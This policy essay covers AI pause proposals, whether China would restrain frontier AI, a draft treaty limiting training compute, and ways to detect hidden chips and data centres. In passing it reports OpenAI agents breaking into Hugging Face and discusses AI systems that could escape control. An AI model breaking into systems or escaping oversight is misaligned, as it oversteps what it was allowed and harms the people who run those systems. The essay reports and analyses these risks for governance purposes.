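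A middle course is for one company to stop and see whether others follow. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against the demand that AI companies "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of that demand. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own organisation, moves staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody else stops.

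This limits what the company can lose. Irving also doubts that companies would be easier to persuade if they only had to promise to pause when others do. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do. Anthropic's delay resembles a small trial of Irving's plan, except that the delay doesn't depend on whether competitors follow.

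Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the companies shouldn't be setting the pace at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown by the whole industry tends to preserve the leader's position. Amodei's request for binding laws partly answers this objection, since a regulator could set limits that Anthropic doesn't like. Until such laws exist, Anthropic decides how long its own waits last.

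### Amodei's position in December

On 6 December, Amodei said that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. It would have to include China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese site DoNews, Amodei thinks such a pause is extremely unlikely, and even less likely to last, but thinks people should try for it. He also welcomed efforts by British prime minister Andy Burnham to win support for global AI safety rules during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

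The condition is almost the same as the one in Anthropic's June report. It is a little more favourable to a pause than what he wrote on 30 November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons then was that authoritarian states might get there first, and a verified global pause would remove that concern. His other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that it can be built safely, would also count against a global pause, so he seems to have decided they matter less than the extra time.

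Amodei thinks a worldwide slowdown is more realistic than a pause. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists the means he has in mind: national regulation, chip export controls, limits on distillation, and faster adoption of safeguards by the companies. He said that in an optimistic scenario these could provide one or two more years for safety work, with a smaller chance of more. In September, "even an extra year or two" had sounded like a modest hope, but by December it was what he expected if things went well.

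## Whether China would restrain its frontier AI

Amodei thinks a global pause that includes China is extremely unlikely, Bessent rules one out, and Tegmark expects China to stop out of self-interest once its leaders understand the danger. All three are predicting whether the Chinese government would be willing to hold back its most advanced AI, and willingness can mean four different things:

1. Do Chinese leaders believe that people could lose control of advanced AI?
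2. Are they trying to build superintelligence?
3. Would they accept limits that applied equally to China and the United States?
4. Would they accept limits that kept China behind?

A joint limit on frontier AI depends more on what Chinese leaders would sign than on the fears they express, which people often quote in arguments about China. Those leaders might be terrified of losing control of AI and still refuse to stop while the United States was ahead. Or they might have no plans for superintelligence but refuse any limit that let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

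### Whether Chinese leaders fear losing control

In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans so that AI always stays under human control (Xi 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*). He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries need to improve their measures against *shikong*. Chinese writers on AI safety use this word for loss of control, but it can also describe a market or a crowd that has got out of hand.

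Xi had already called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, in April 2025. That September, the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is official guidance and not law, made preventing *shikong* one of its principles. The idea is now established in Chinese policy, but Xi may not mean the same thing by it as Hubinger or Tegmark. The same part of the keynote deals with misuse, which was also the main worry of the minister of state security, Chen Yixin.

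Some of China's leading scientists share their Western colleagues' worries about AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, has signed joint statements with Yoshua Bengio and others through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Strict government enforcement of this red line would rule out fully automated recursive self-improvement, which is much more than Washington or Beijing has proposed. Yao probably has some influence, since Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024, but Xi's admiration for his career doesn't mean that Xi shares his fears about AI.

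China also has binding AI rules. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could sway opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules show that Beijing can make companies hold back a product until officials are satisfied, as any limit on frontier AI would require. They are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI. Officials mainly care about what a chatbot tells the public, and the 2023 rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, so a Chinese laboratory wouldn't need approval under them to use a model internally to help build its successor.

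In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments on testing, data security and transparency. In May of that year, Zhipu signed international commitments in Seoul that included a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep severe risks below certain thresholds. This is the closest any Chinese developer has come to promising restraint, although Zhipu would set the thresholds itself and judge whether its models exceeded them.

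The companies have published little to show that they keep such promises. In its paper on the US and China in 2028, Anthropic cites a count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety test results. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips for China, so it has a reason to choose unflattering figures. The count also misses any company that tests its models but shows the results only to regulators. But outsiders can't rely on tests they never see, and tests designed to satisfy Chinese regulators would probably reveal little about loss of control.

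Xiao (2026), who works on international security at Tsinghua, sees attitudes changing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.AI have both recently talked in public about AGI, stressing safety tests and responsible deployment.

People near the top of the Chinese government, then, probably know about the risk of losing control of AI and take it somewhat seriously. None of this evidence shows that they fear it more than falling behind.

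### Whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence

At the Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi also said that China had to face up to its weaknesses in AI, redouble its efforts and mobilise the whole country to master advanced chips and basic software. This is some of the best evidence that Beijing doesn't intend to stay behind the United States. But a country can want to match American models and stop depending on American chips without wanting to build AI far more capable than the best human experts.

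The government's spending fits the more modest aim. A national AI fund launched in January 2025 had 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, while Alibaba alone has announced a $53 billion investment plan. The state's latest chip fund, set up in 2024, was almost six times as large as the AI fund. In August 2025 the government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. These are the priorities of a government that wants self-sufficiency and economic growth. They don't look like Aschenbrenner's national project, or at least not one pursued openly.

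Chinese companies' open release of their models is harder to interpret. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have all published the weights of powerful models for anyone to download, and Xi encouraged open-source AI in his keynote. A developer can't recall dangerous weights once they are published, so a government that seriously feared losing control of AI should become more reluctant to allow open release as models improve. But a government hoping to dominate the world with a secret superintelligence would not want its companies to share their best work with American competitors either. Open release therefore counts against China having either motive. It also has an ordinary commercial explanation, because a company that is behind can win users by offering its models for free while the leaders charge for theirs.

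Openness can also help with safety. According to Xiao, an open Z.AI model helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The companies are more ambitious than the state appears to be. Alibaba's investment plan is meant to lead to superintelligence, and Liang has said for years that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. To impose a limit, Beijing would have to stop its own most successful companies from pursuing these goals.

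### The summits of 2026

Before 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held only one official meeting about AI, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, explain that it stalled because the two sides' political and technical officials were mismatched.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Neither side gave AI much prominence at first. Neither *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, nor the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit mentions it. Bessent announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

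Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials had met in New York beforehand and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The next exchange is to take place "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

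They also use different names for the technology. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Despite its name, what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue covers AI in general and is not a negotiation about whether to build systems that far exceed human experts.

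Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to raise through the U.S.-China channel or what the two governments would have to tell each other. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would be a good test, because a government might prefer to keep such an embarrassing failure quiet.

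The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to use it to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them.

The two governments gave different accounts of the summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what this meant. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced a more specific agreement the next day, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

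Xinhua's account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither of these. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

Beijing may have left things out of its account. It confirmed the May agreement only several days after the summit, and a rule about people making military decisions would fit Xi's remarks on human control. It would also extend Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Still, until Beijing confirms the new agreement, the evidence that it accepted anything beyond talks comes from interviews with Trump and Bessent.

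### Talks are not limits

The two governments could do everything they agreed to in 2026 and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. The incident channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. The military rule covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit the power of the systems companies build. "Minimum guardrails" might one day mean a limit on development, but BigGo Finance reported that on the day Trump announced them, he also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

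Some people have compared the incident channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, a precedent that is only partly encouraging. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban less than two months later, but they didn't sign their first treaty limiting long-range missiles until 1972. The United States and China don't have nine years to reach a comparable agreement on AI if powerful AI is as close as Amodei thinks.

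The summits provide some evidence of what Chinese leaders fear. Xi raised human control of AI in a private meeting with the American president as well as in public speeches, and his government wants to be warned of foreign AI accidents. But neither government has reported discussing limits on AI, so the summits provide almost no evidence about whether China would accept them.

### Whether Beijing would accept equal limits

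No American government has offered China a limit on frontier AI that would bind both countries equally, so China has never had to accept or refuse one. After Shenzhen, Bessent still said that American companies had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at home because he wanted to preserve that lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that the United States wanted China to slow down alone.

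One argument holds that China's position depends on what Washington offers. Xiao describes an American government that wants to discuss shared risks but also treats Chinese AI as a threat and keeps adding restrictions. Xiao thinks it would help if neither side announced new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. In November, the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Private proposals also draw suspicion. Chinese state media treated Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to protect America's advantage.

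The argument explains well why Beijing hasn't agreed to a limit, but it doesn't show that Beijing would agree to a fair one. Chinese leaders could also propose that both countries stop at the same point. If they expected Washington to refuse, they would risk little by proposing it, and the refusal would make the Americans look reckless. As of September, Xiao could find no public Chinese agenda for the talks, and noted that this left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

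Most of China's proposals would spread AI rather than limit it. In his keynote, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and promised to build centres for applying AI with several groups of countries. He also celebrated the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and asked for a global framework for governing AI, with a large role for the United Nations. Xi could later add a limit to the framework, but so far it looks more like an attempt to win over poorer countries, many of which would rather have access to AI than restrictions on it.

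Experts in both countries who want the dialogue to succeed also tend to avoid the subject. Xiao suggests starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, shared methods of evaluating models, incident reporting and emergency contacts in each government, and calls it unrealistic to expect more than managed competition. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical advice rather than anything like an arms control negotiation, and to leave out export controls and open-source policy. This is sensible advice for keeping a fragile dialogue going, but if both governments follow it, they could talk for years without either learning whether the other would accept a limit.

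### Whether Beijing would accept a limit that kept it behind

A limit with the same wording for both countries can still treat them unequally. Suppose China's AI is seven months behind America's, and both countries agree to freeze their AI where it is. China would stay seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If they instead agreed on a ceiling at the present American level, Chinese companies could keep advancing for seven months until they caught up. Beijing would prefer the ceiling, while anyone in Washington who thought the American lead kept democracies safe would prefer the freeze.

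In his keynote, Xi objected to countries putting their own security above that of others. He was speaking generally, but a permanent American advantage would be hard to reconcile with his position.

China has joined some nuclear arms control efforts and refused others. In 2020 it refused to join talks with the United States and Russia, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. But in 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, although it had carried out only about 45, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and so had far less test data. It signed once it had finished its own last series of tests and had weapons it could rely on. By analogy, Beijing might accept second place in AI, but only once its own systems were good enough that nobody could coerce it. The analogy is imperfect because a country with a few hundred nuclear warheads can deter one with thousands,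 and nobody knows whether weaker AI could deter stronger AI in the same way.

China's willingness to restrain its AI also depends on how far behind its leaders expect to be. If they think the gap is about to grow, freezing it at seven months might be attractive. If they think they are about to catch up, a freeze would mean giving up a race they would probably win. Asia Times (2026) found that Chinese commentators and state media expected to catch up in July. They thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing, and that further restrictions would only make China more self-reliant. The Politburo may not share these views, which appeared just after Kimi K3 had done so well. By November, people close to Moonshot, Kimi's developer, were expecting longer gaps between its models.

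Fear of losing control could outweigh all this, but Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that Chinese leaders would have to feel it much more strongly than American leaders. Evidence that they are equally worried is therefore not enough to show that China would accept a freeze.

### How the two sides use this record

Supporters of the entente can point out that Xi has told his party to catch up, that Chinese companies publish powerful models but few safety results, and that three summits have produced no limits on development. They can add that Chinese leaders lose nothing by talking about human control. On this view, democracies should assume that China will keep developing frontier AI until it signs an agreement they can verify, and should protect their lead in the meantime.

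People who want a joint limit look at the same three summits and see that the two governments went more than two years without official talks on AI, then agreed to a dialogue and an emergency channel within five months. They can also point to China's tight control of its companies, to scientists such as Yao, and to the lack of any visible state project to build superintelligence. They think the United States is using Chinese behaviour to justify a race without having tested whether China wants one.

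Supporters of a lead also object that China may be talking to buy time. A country that is behind gains from anything that slows the leader, so it has a reason to prolong negotiations. If American companies worked at half speed during six months of talks and Chinese companies didn't slow down, the American lead would shrink by three months. Chinese officials might also learn from American testing methods, or get chip restrictions relaxed as a gesture of goodwill.

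There is a real danger that talks will give China extra time if the United States makes concessions before it gets a commitment in return. It hasn't done so yet. American companies have not slowed down for the talks, and Washington tightened its chip rules while they were under way. Talks on these terms give China very little extra time. The danger is therefore a reason to make sure the two countries slow down together rather than to avoid talks.

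Neither side needs to be sure about China to justify its strategy. In the worked comparison above, a deal needed about a one in three chance of holding to be worth pursuing if alignment was equally likely to be easy or hard. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the real chance is above or below that. Pessimists about alignment need a much lower chance, and could reasonably seek a deal even if they thought China would probably refuse.

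### What would settle the question

China would show restraint most convincingly if Beijing stopped a Chinese company from training a more capable model because of the danger of losing control, let outsiders confirm that the company had stopped, and stuck to this while American models were still ahead. That would show that Chinese leaders feared the technology and would accept a disadvantage to limit it. A company that delayed a model because it couldn't get enough chips, as Moonshot may have to, would not be showing restraint.

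China is very unlikely to do this by itself, for the same reasons that American companies won't. But several smaller steps would also be informative:

| What Beijing might do | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Require approval for powerful models that companies use only in-house | It worries about what AI might do inside a laboratory, and not only about what it tells the public |
| Stop a company from publishing a model's weights because the model could escape control | It will give up some commercial success and influence abroad for the sake of safety |
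| Formally propose the same ceiling for both countries | It is open to equal limits, at least in principle |
| Accept a freeze that left it several months behind | It fears losing control more than it fears second place |

A Chinese refusal would be just as informative, but only if the United States had made an offer. If Washington formally proposed a limit that bound American and Chinese companies equally and that both sides could check, and Beijing turned it down without suggesting another, Bessent's view of China would look right. Trump and Xi next expect to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

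## What a binding limit would contain and how it would be checked

If Washington did make Beijing a formal offer, it could start from a draft treaty that researchers at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The researchers admit that nobody yet has the political will to sign it, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls it only an example of what such an agreement might look like.

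### The draft agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could veto decisions by a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Other countries would join a wider coalition, because Scher and colleagues think a pause by those two countries alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

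Members would promise not to build superintelligence. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft instead limits computation, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform.

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
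| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Companies already exceed these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

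Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it at a registered and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to produce a register of these clusters. Owners would keep their chips but could not move them without notice and approval. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a registered site. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

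The most controversial part is a limit on research. It would cover work on more efficient training methods, ways to spread training over many sites, and better AI chips, but not applications such as drug discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computation would fail unless research is limited too.

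Members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans against any country that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member taking such action would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems.

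This ban would bind the United States from the start and require it to give up its lead, unlike a ban imposed by a winner. It also has a serious gap, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The Baruch Plan failed partly over a similar veto. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country could then only leave the agreement or attack a nuclear power. The threat of force is therefore much more credible against smaller countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most.

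### A narrower deal on automated research

After the July 2026 letter on pacing, the American think tank IFP proposed a more limited plan. Governments would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to products or safety work. AI capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to check that they are followed.

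Companies would give up far less under this deal, so both governments might find it easier to accept, but it could be harder to check. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. A model that designs a better training method and a model that repairs a customer's software both write code, and may do so on the same chips.

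The draft agreement now has this problem too, because it concentrates on stopping new training. Scher and colleagues chose that focus because they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research much. Since then AI has begun to speed up that research considerably, at least at Anthropic, so an agreement that started now would also have to control how companies use the models they already have.

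Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a compromise between the two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, the United States and China would audit each other's data centres and raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and spend around ten years using those systems to solve alignment.

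### Finding the chips

All three plans require each government to know where the other's chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

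Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, so inspectors would also use satellites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container.

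A government that wanted to hide a site could hide it better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 would need about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A government might be able to generate that secretly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers are powerful enough. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a site of this size could operate under the sea. It would be hard to find once it was running, but satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying ships would have a good chance of spotting the construction.

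The biggest gap is therefore in finding medium-sized sites, and better satellite pictures alone are unlikely to close it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining them with inspections and suppliers' records, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Ordering too much cooling equipment could expose a cheat. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre.

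### Watching data centres and checking what they compute

At a registered site, inspectors first have to make sure that nobody removes or adds chips. People, cameras and seals can do this now. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In a data centre, a broken seal or a serial number missing from the register would be a warning.

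Finding out what the chips are calculating is harder. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from a hardware engineering firm, gives examples of what governments might want to confirm:

- A group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones.
- The model a company uses for its own research is the one that passed certain safety tests.
- A training run follows the code and data that both sides agreed to.

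Inspectors can record the data passing between machines and repeat some of the declared calculations on trusted chips. If the results don't match, the operator may have run something it didn't declare. Unexpected power use would be another sign of this. Inspectors can also slow the connections between chips, because the training methods of 2025 needed much faster connections than running a finished model did.

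These tools are still at an early stage. In 2026, Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was testing similar methods on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tried to defeat them. Both tests are tiny compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the tools for Plan A will take one to two years, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates a few years if governments make a serious effort. Governments would have to install special hardware in data centres and build a jointly trusted data centre where each country could run checks without seeing the other's secrets. Secure controls inside the chips might take two to five years.

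Until then, inspectors would need to stay on site. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the draft would require the operator to switch them off. This is crude and expensive, but it works with any chip, and it would give companies a strong reason to help develop a better method.

Inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see military or commercial secrets. An article on War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that protecting those secrets can leave doubts about cheating, which opponents of the deal can use to demand more access. Amodo proposes letting inspectors confirm a few narrow claims without seeing a model's weights or a company's data. That would help a lot if the verification equipment worked, but each country would still have to trust devices that its rival had helped to design.

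### Whistleblowers and spies

Human sources need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says they could be used within a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. If fifty of those people stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, a foreign intelligence agency might well notice. The draft would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families.

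A cheat could also spread training over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would take tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that some of those technicians would probably talk. The prospect of leaks is more reassuring about companies than about governments, because an engineer who reported a secret Chinese military project would risk prison or worse, even if China had promised in the treaty to protect whistleblowers.

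### How much a hidden data centre could train

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform about 10^15 useful operations per second. The time a hidden site needs to reach the draft's limit is then:

seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15)

For 10,000 chips, this is 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. The next table compares the times for clusters of different sizes with the dates by which Scher and colleagues hope to register them.

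| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the limit | Target date for registration | Training possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | 3,100 times the limit |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | 310 times |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 31 times |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 3 times |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Half the limit |

Most of the target dates come at about the time a site could finish one banned training run, so even a search that went to plan might miss a violation or two. A site that stayed hidden for years would be much worse. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures include 1.12 million chips in China, and the remaining 1.5% of those would be about 17,000. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in a year, roughly as many as the largest training runs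 of 2025 used. The hidden share could be larger, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Even so, the AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project with 1.5% of a country's chips would take more than a decade to build something that could give it a decisive advantage. The covert project would need chips for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, as well as for a large training run, and it would have far fewer chips than the leading companies have today. The estimate is much less reassuring if the covert project starts with a copy of a model that can already do most AI research.

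### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Nuclear treaties show that rivals can let each other's inspectors into sensitive sites. Under the START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. An earlier treaty on medium-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections, including continuous checks on vehicles leaving missile factories.

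But these arrangements took a long time. START took nine years to negotiate, with interruptions, and another three to take effect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in 1990, after each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site. An AI agreement on that timetable could easily come too late. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with declarations and emergency contacts and adding limits in stages. Governments could move faster with a rough interim deal covering only the largest data centres, and check compliance with spies, satellites and inspectors while engineers built better tools.

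Arms control agreements can also collapse. START and its successor lasted about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years. The AI Futures Project's list of suggestions for further research, also called *Plan A*, mentions researcher Tom Davidson's objection that chips would pile up like "dry tinder" during a deal. If the deal failed, companies could quickly use them all to build more capable AI. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger, and the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council do so.

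Governments could also limit only what they can detect. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise exempt sites too small for satellites to find. This would be riskier than exempting underground tests was, because developers can do more each year with a site of the same size.

### When training gets cheaper every year

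Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in about two years and about 40 in five. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did the year before. Together, these trends would cut the power needed for the same training from 10 megawatts, a site large enough for satellites to find, to one megawatt in about 18 months.

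AI may be making this problem worse. At the top of Cotra's range for Anthropic, algorithms improve three times as fast as before. If that happened everywhere, the computation needed would fall 27-fold in a year instead of threefold.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, and lets the technical body lower the thresholds. A research ban could prevent much of the work without preventing all of it, because most researchers obey the law and need salaries and computing power for experiments. But a few people with ordinary computers and a good idea could easily escape notice. A single design, the transformer behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress. A ban might also face constitutional problems in the United States. A 1946 law makes some information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen discovers it, and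 the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates free speech.

The AI Futures Project would rather solve alignment within a decade or two, before dangerous training becomes cheap enough to do without large data centres and the agreement becomes unworkable. That plan is reasonable if alignment takes ten years, but if it takes fifty, governments would have to enforce something like the research ban for decades.

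### How much cheating an agreement can tolerate

A hidden project's progress equals its speed multiplied by the time it stays hidden. Suppose a project has so few chips that it moves at 5% of the speed of today's leading companies, and nobody finds it for four years. It would make 2.4 months of progress at the normal pace. Such a project in China would still be behind if the agreement had preserved a seven-month American lead, but ahead if both countries had stopped at the same ceiling. China would therefore have to cheat more to pull ahead under a freeze that preserves the American lead, though Beijing is less likely to accept that kind of freeze.

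A lead is much less useful if the hidden project might lose control of its AI. The important distance is then from the ceiling to the first system that could escape and cause a catastrophe. The same hidden project would need 20 years to cover that distance if it equals 12 months of normal progress, but a little over three years if it equals two months, and perhaps much less if its AI could speed up the research.

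An agreement can survive a fair amount of cheating if it stops AI progress early, but it needs almost perfect inspections if it waits until AI is close to automating its own development. IFP's narrower deal would let capabilities keep growing until companies reached a threshold, so governments would have to catch violations very quickly unless they set that threshold well below the dangerous level.

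How much cheating is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Someone who thinks a race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster should accept an agreement that leaves a 10% chance of a hidden project causing the same disaster.

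## Chip export controls: Anthropic's case and the objections

If fewer chips reached China, inspectors would have fewer hidden ones to look for there. The United States has been trying to keep the most advanced chips out since October 2022. Amodei sees these export controls as one of the main ways to preserve the democracies' lead. Some people who would rather stop the race also support the controls, but critics think they make an agreement with Beijing less likely.

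### How the controls work

Most export controls require the seller to get a licence rather than banning the sale outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, can grant or refuse the licence. The rules on AI cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. They also cover many products made abroad with American technology, so the US government can stop a factory in Taiwan from making advanced chips for a Chinese company.

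The policy has changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and it has since let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China case by case. The rules also left a large gap by covering the sale of chips but not their rental. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

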